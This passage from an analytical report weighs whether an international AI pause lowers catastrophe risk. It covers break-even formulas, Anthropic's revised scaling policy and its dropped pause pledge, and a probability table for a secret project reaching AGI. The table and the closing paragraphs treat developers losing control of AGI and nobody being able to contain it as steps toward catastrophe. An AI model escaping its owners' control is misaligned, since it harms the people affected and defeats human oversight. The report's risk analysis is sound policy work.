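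MIRI also disagrees with the critics about the race itself. It expects a race to end in extinction, so it sees little difference between a failed pause and no pause. If r is 90 percent and f is 95 percent, the break-even point is 94 percent. Supporters of a treaty accept that signing one would give up real benefits, surrender the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course is more dangerous.

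The AI Futures Project is closer to the critics on whether a full halt could last. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's forecasters expect a complete and permanent pause to fall apart within years or decades, after which the race would resume, possibly when relations between the countries were worse. This is one reason they prefer Plan A, which delays superintelligence by ten years in their scenario.

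According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he also thinks losing control of AI is more likely than not under current race conditions. If r is just over 50 percent and f is 95 percent, a pause should have at least about a 50 percent chance of holding. A full halt that was almost certain to collapse would not meet that threshold.

But a pause that falls apart openly is different from one that a secret project wins. If the countries simply go back to racing, the risk may be about the same as if they had never stopped, or lower if they did useful safety research. Suppose it is the same. The pause then makes things worse only in the cases where a lone project wins, and it is still safer overall if

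P(lone project wins) ÷ P(pause holds) < (r − s) ÷ (f − r).

If the risk from a race (r) is 80 percent and the risk from a lone project winning (f) is 95 percent, a pause lowers the overall risk as long as the lone project is less than almost five times as likely to win as the pause is to hold. With r at 28 percent, that limit falls to about a third. If a pause had a 40 percent chance of holding, a 50 percent chance of collapsing into a race and a 10 percent chance of losing to a lone project, the overall risk would be 52 percent with r at 80 percent, and 26 percent with r at 28 percent. The possibility of collapse therefore reduces the expected benefit of a pause, but gives little reason to expect harm unless the collapse would also leave the countries more hostile or rushed.

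### Anthropic's changed pledge

Anthropic has had to decide whether one company should stop when its competitors don't. In its first safety policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that unconditional promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

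Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. It found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the old policy's strongest protections, such as security against the most capable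 state hackers.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, gives his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thinks that meeting the old requirements for the next levels of danger could have meant pausing for years. Because the evidence of danger was unclear, he expected outsiders to see a unilateral pause as a false alarm. But he thinks one might some day be the best way to warn people.

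Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It added in April 2026 that it might also pause in other circumstances.

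The first exception fits Gan's results, in which a leader can safely use its lead to pause for a while. Anthropic is usually in a weaker position than Gan's leader, because it has several competitors, some of them close behind, and they can hire its staff. Its argument is therefore more convincing for a company than for a country with a long lead. The argument also suits Anthropic commercially, and the company judges for itself whether it has a significant lead.

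Critics objected to the broken promise as well as to the reasoning. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky answers that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that the promise was binding. This is relevant to governments negotiating a pause, because a promise to stop whatever others do is easy to drop when it becomes hard to keep. A treaty therefore needs conditions that its members will still want to meet when that happens.

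### Multiplying out the chain

The break-even formula treats failure as a single event, but a lone project causes a catastrophe only if several conditions are met in sequence. The table gives an example probability for each condition, assuming all the earlier ones are met. It also shows how the final answer changes when one probability varies across a plausible range and the others stay fixed.

| Condition | Example | Range | Risk of catastrophe across the range |
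|---|---|---|---|
| A pause is in force | 100% | Fixed | 2.6% |
| Somebody defects or carries on outside it | 60% | 30–90% | 1.3–4.0% |
| The project has enough chips, people and time | 30% | 5–95% | 0.4–8.4% |
| Nobody finds it and stops it | 70% | 20–95% | 0.8–3.6% |
| It reaches AGI | 50% | 20–90% | 1.1–4.8% |
| The owners misuse the AGI or lose control of it | 60% | 30–90% | 1.3–4.0% |
| Nobody can contain it | 70% | 30–95% | 1.1–3.6% |

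With the example values, the product is

1 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.6 percent.

The 70 percent chance of escaping discovery is close to Gan's figure of 68 percent, which is a secret programme's chance of success under the weakest monitoring that would deter a cheater. The other values are guesses, and the 2.6 percent is no more reliable than they are.

Halving the probability of any one condition halves the estimate, so the conditions that matter most are those whose probabilities could realistically vary most. The project's resources have the largest effect, changing the estimate by a factor of 19, because a criminal group would almost certainly have too few chips and a superpower would almost certainly have enough. This supports the emphasis on controlling chips in most pause proposals.

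Resources also affect several other conditions. Suppose a superpower has a 10 percent chance of defecting and, if it defects, a 95 percent chance of having what it needs, a 90 percent chance that nobody stops it, and a 90 percent chance of reaching AGI. If there is then a 60 percent chance of misuse or loss of control and an 80 percent chance that nobody can contain the result, the risk of catastrophe is 3.7 percent. If the same six probabilities for small groups are 60, 5, 50, 30, 80 and 50 percent, the risk is about 0.2 percent. In this example, the superpower is one-sixth as likely to defect but contributes about 20 times as much risk.

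In the chain, the risk after failure also depends on whether failure means that somebody defects or that a lone project reaches AGI. In the first example, somebody defects 60 percent of the time, and catastrophe follows in about 4 percent of those cases. A lone project reaches AGI 6 percent of the time, and catastrophe follows in 42 percent of those cases. A critic who thinks a pause will probably fail, and that failure carries a 95 percent risk, must believe that most defections would end in catastrophe, which is more plausible if the defector is a superpower.
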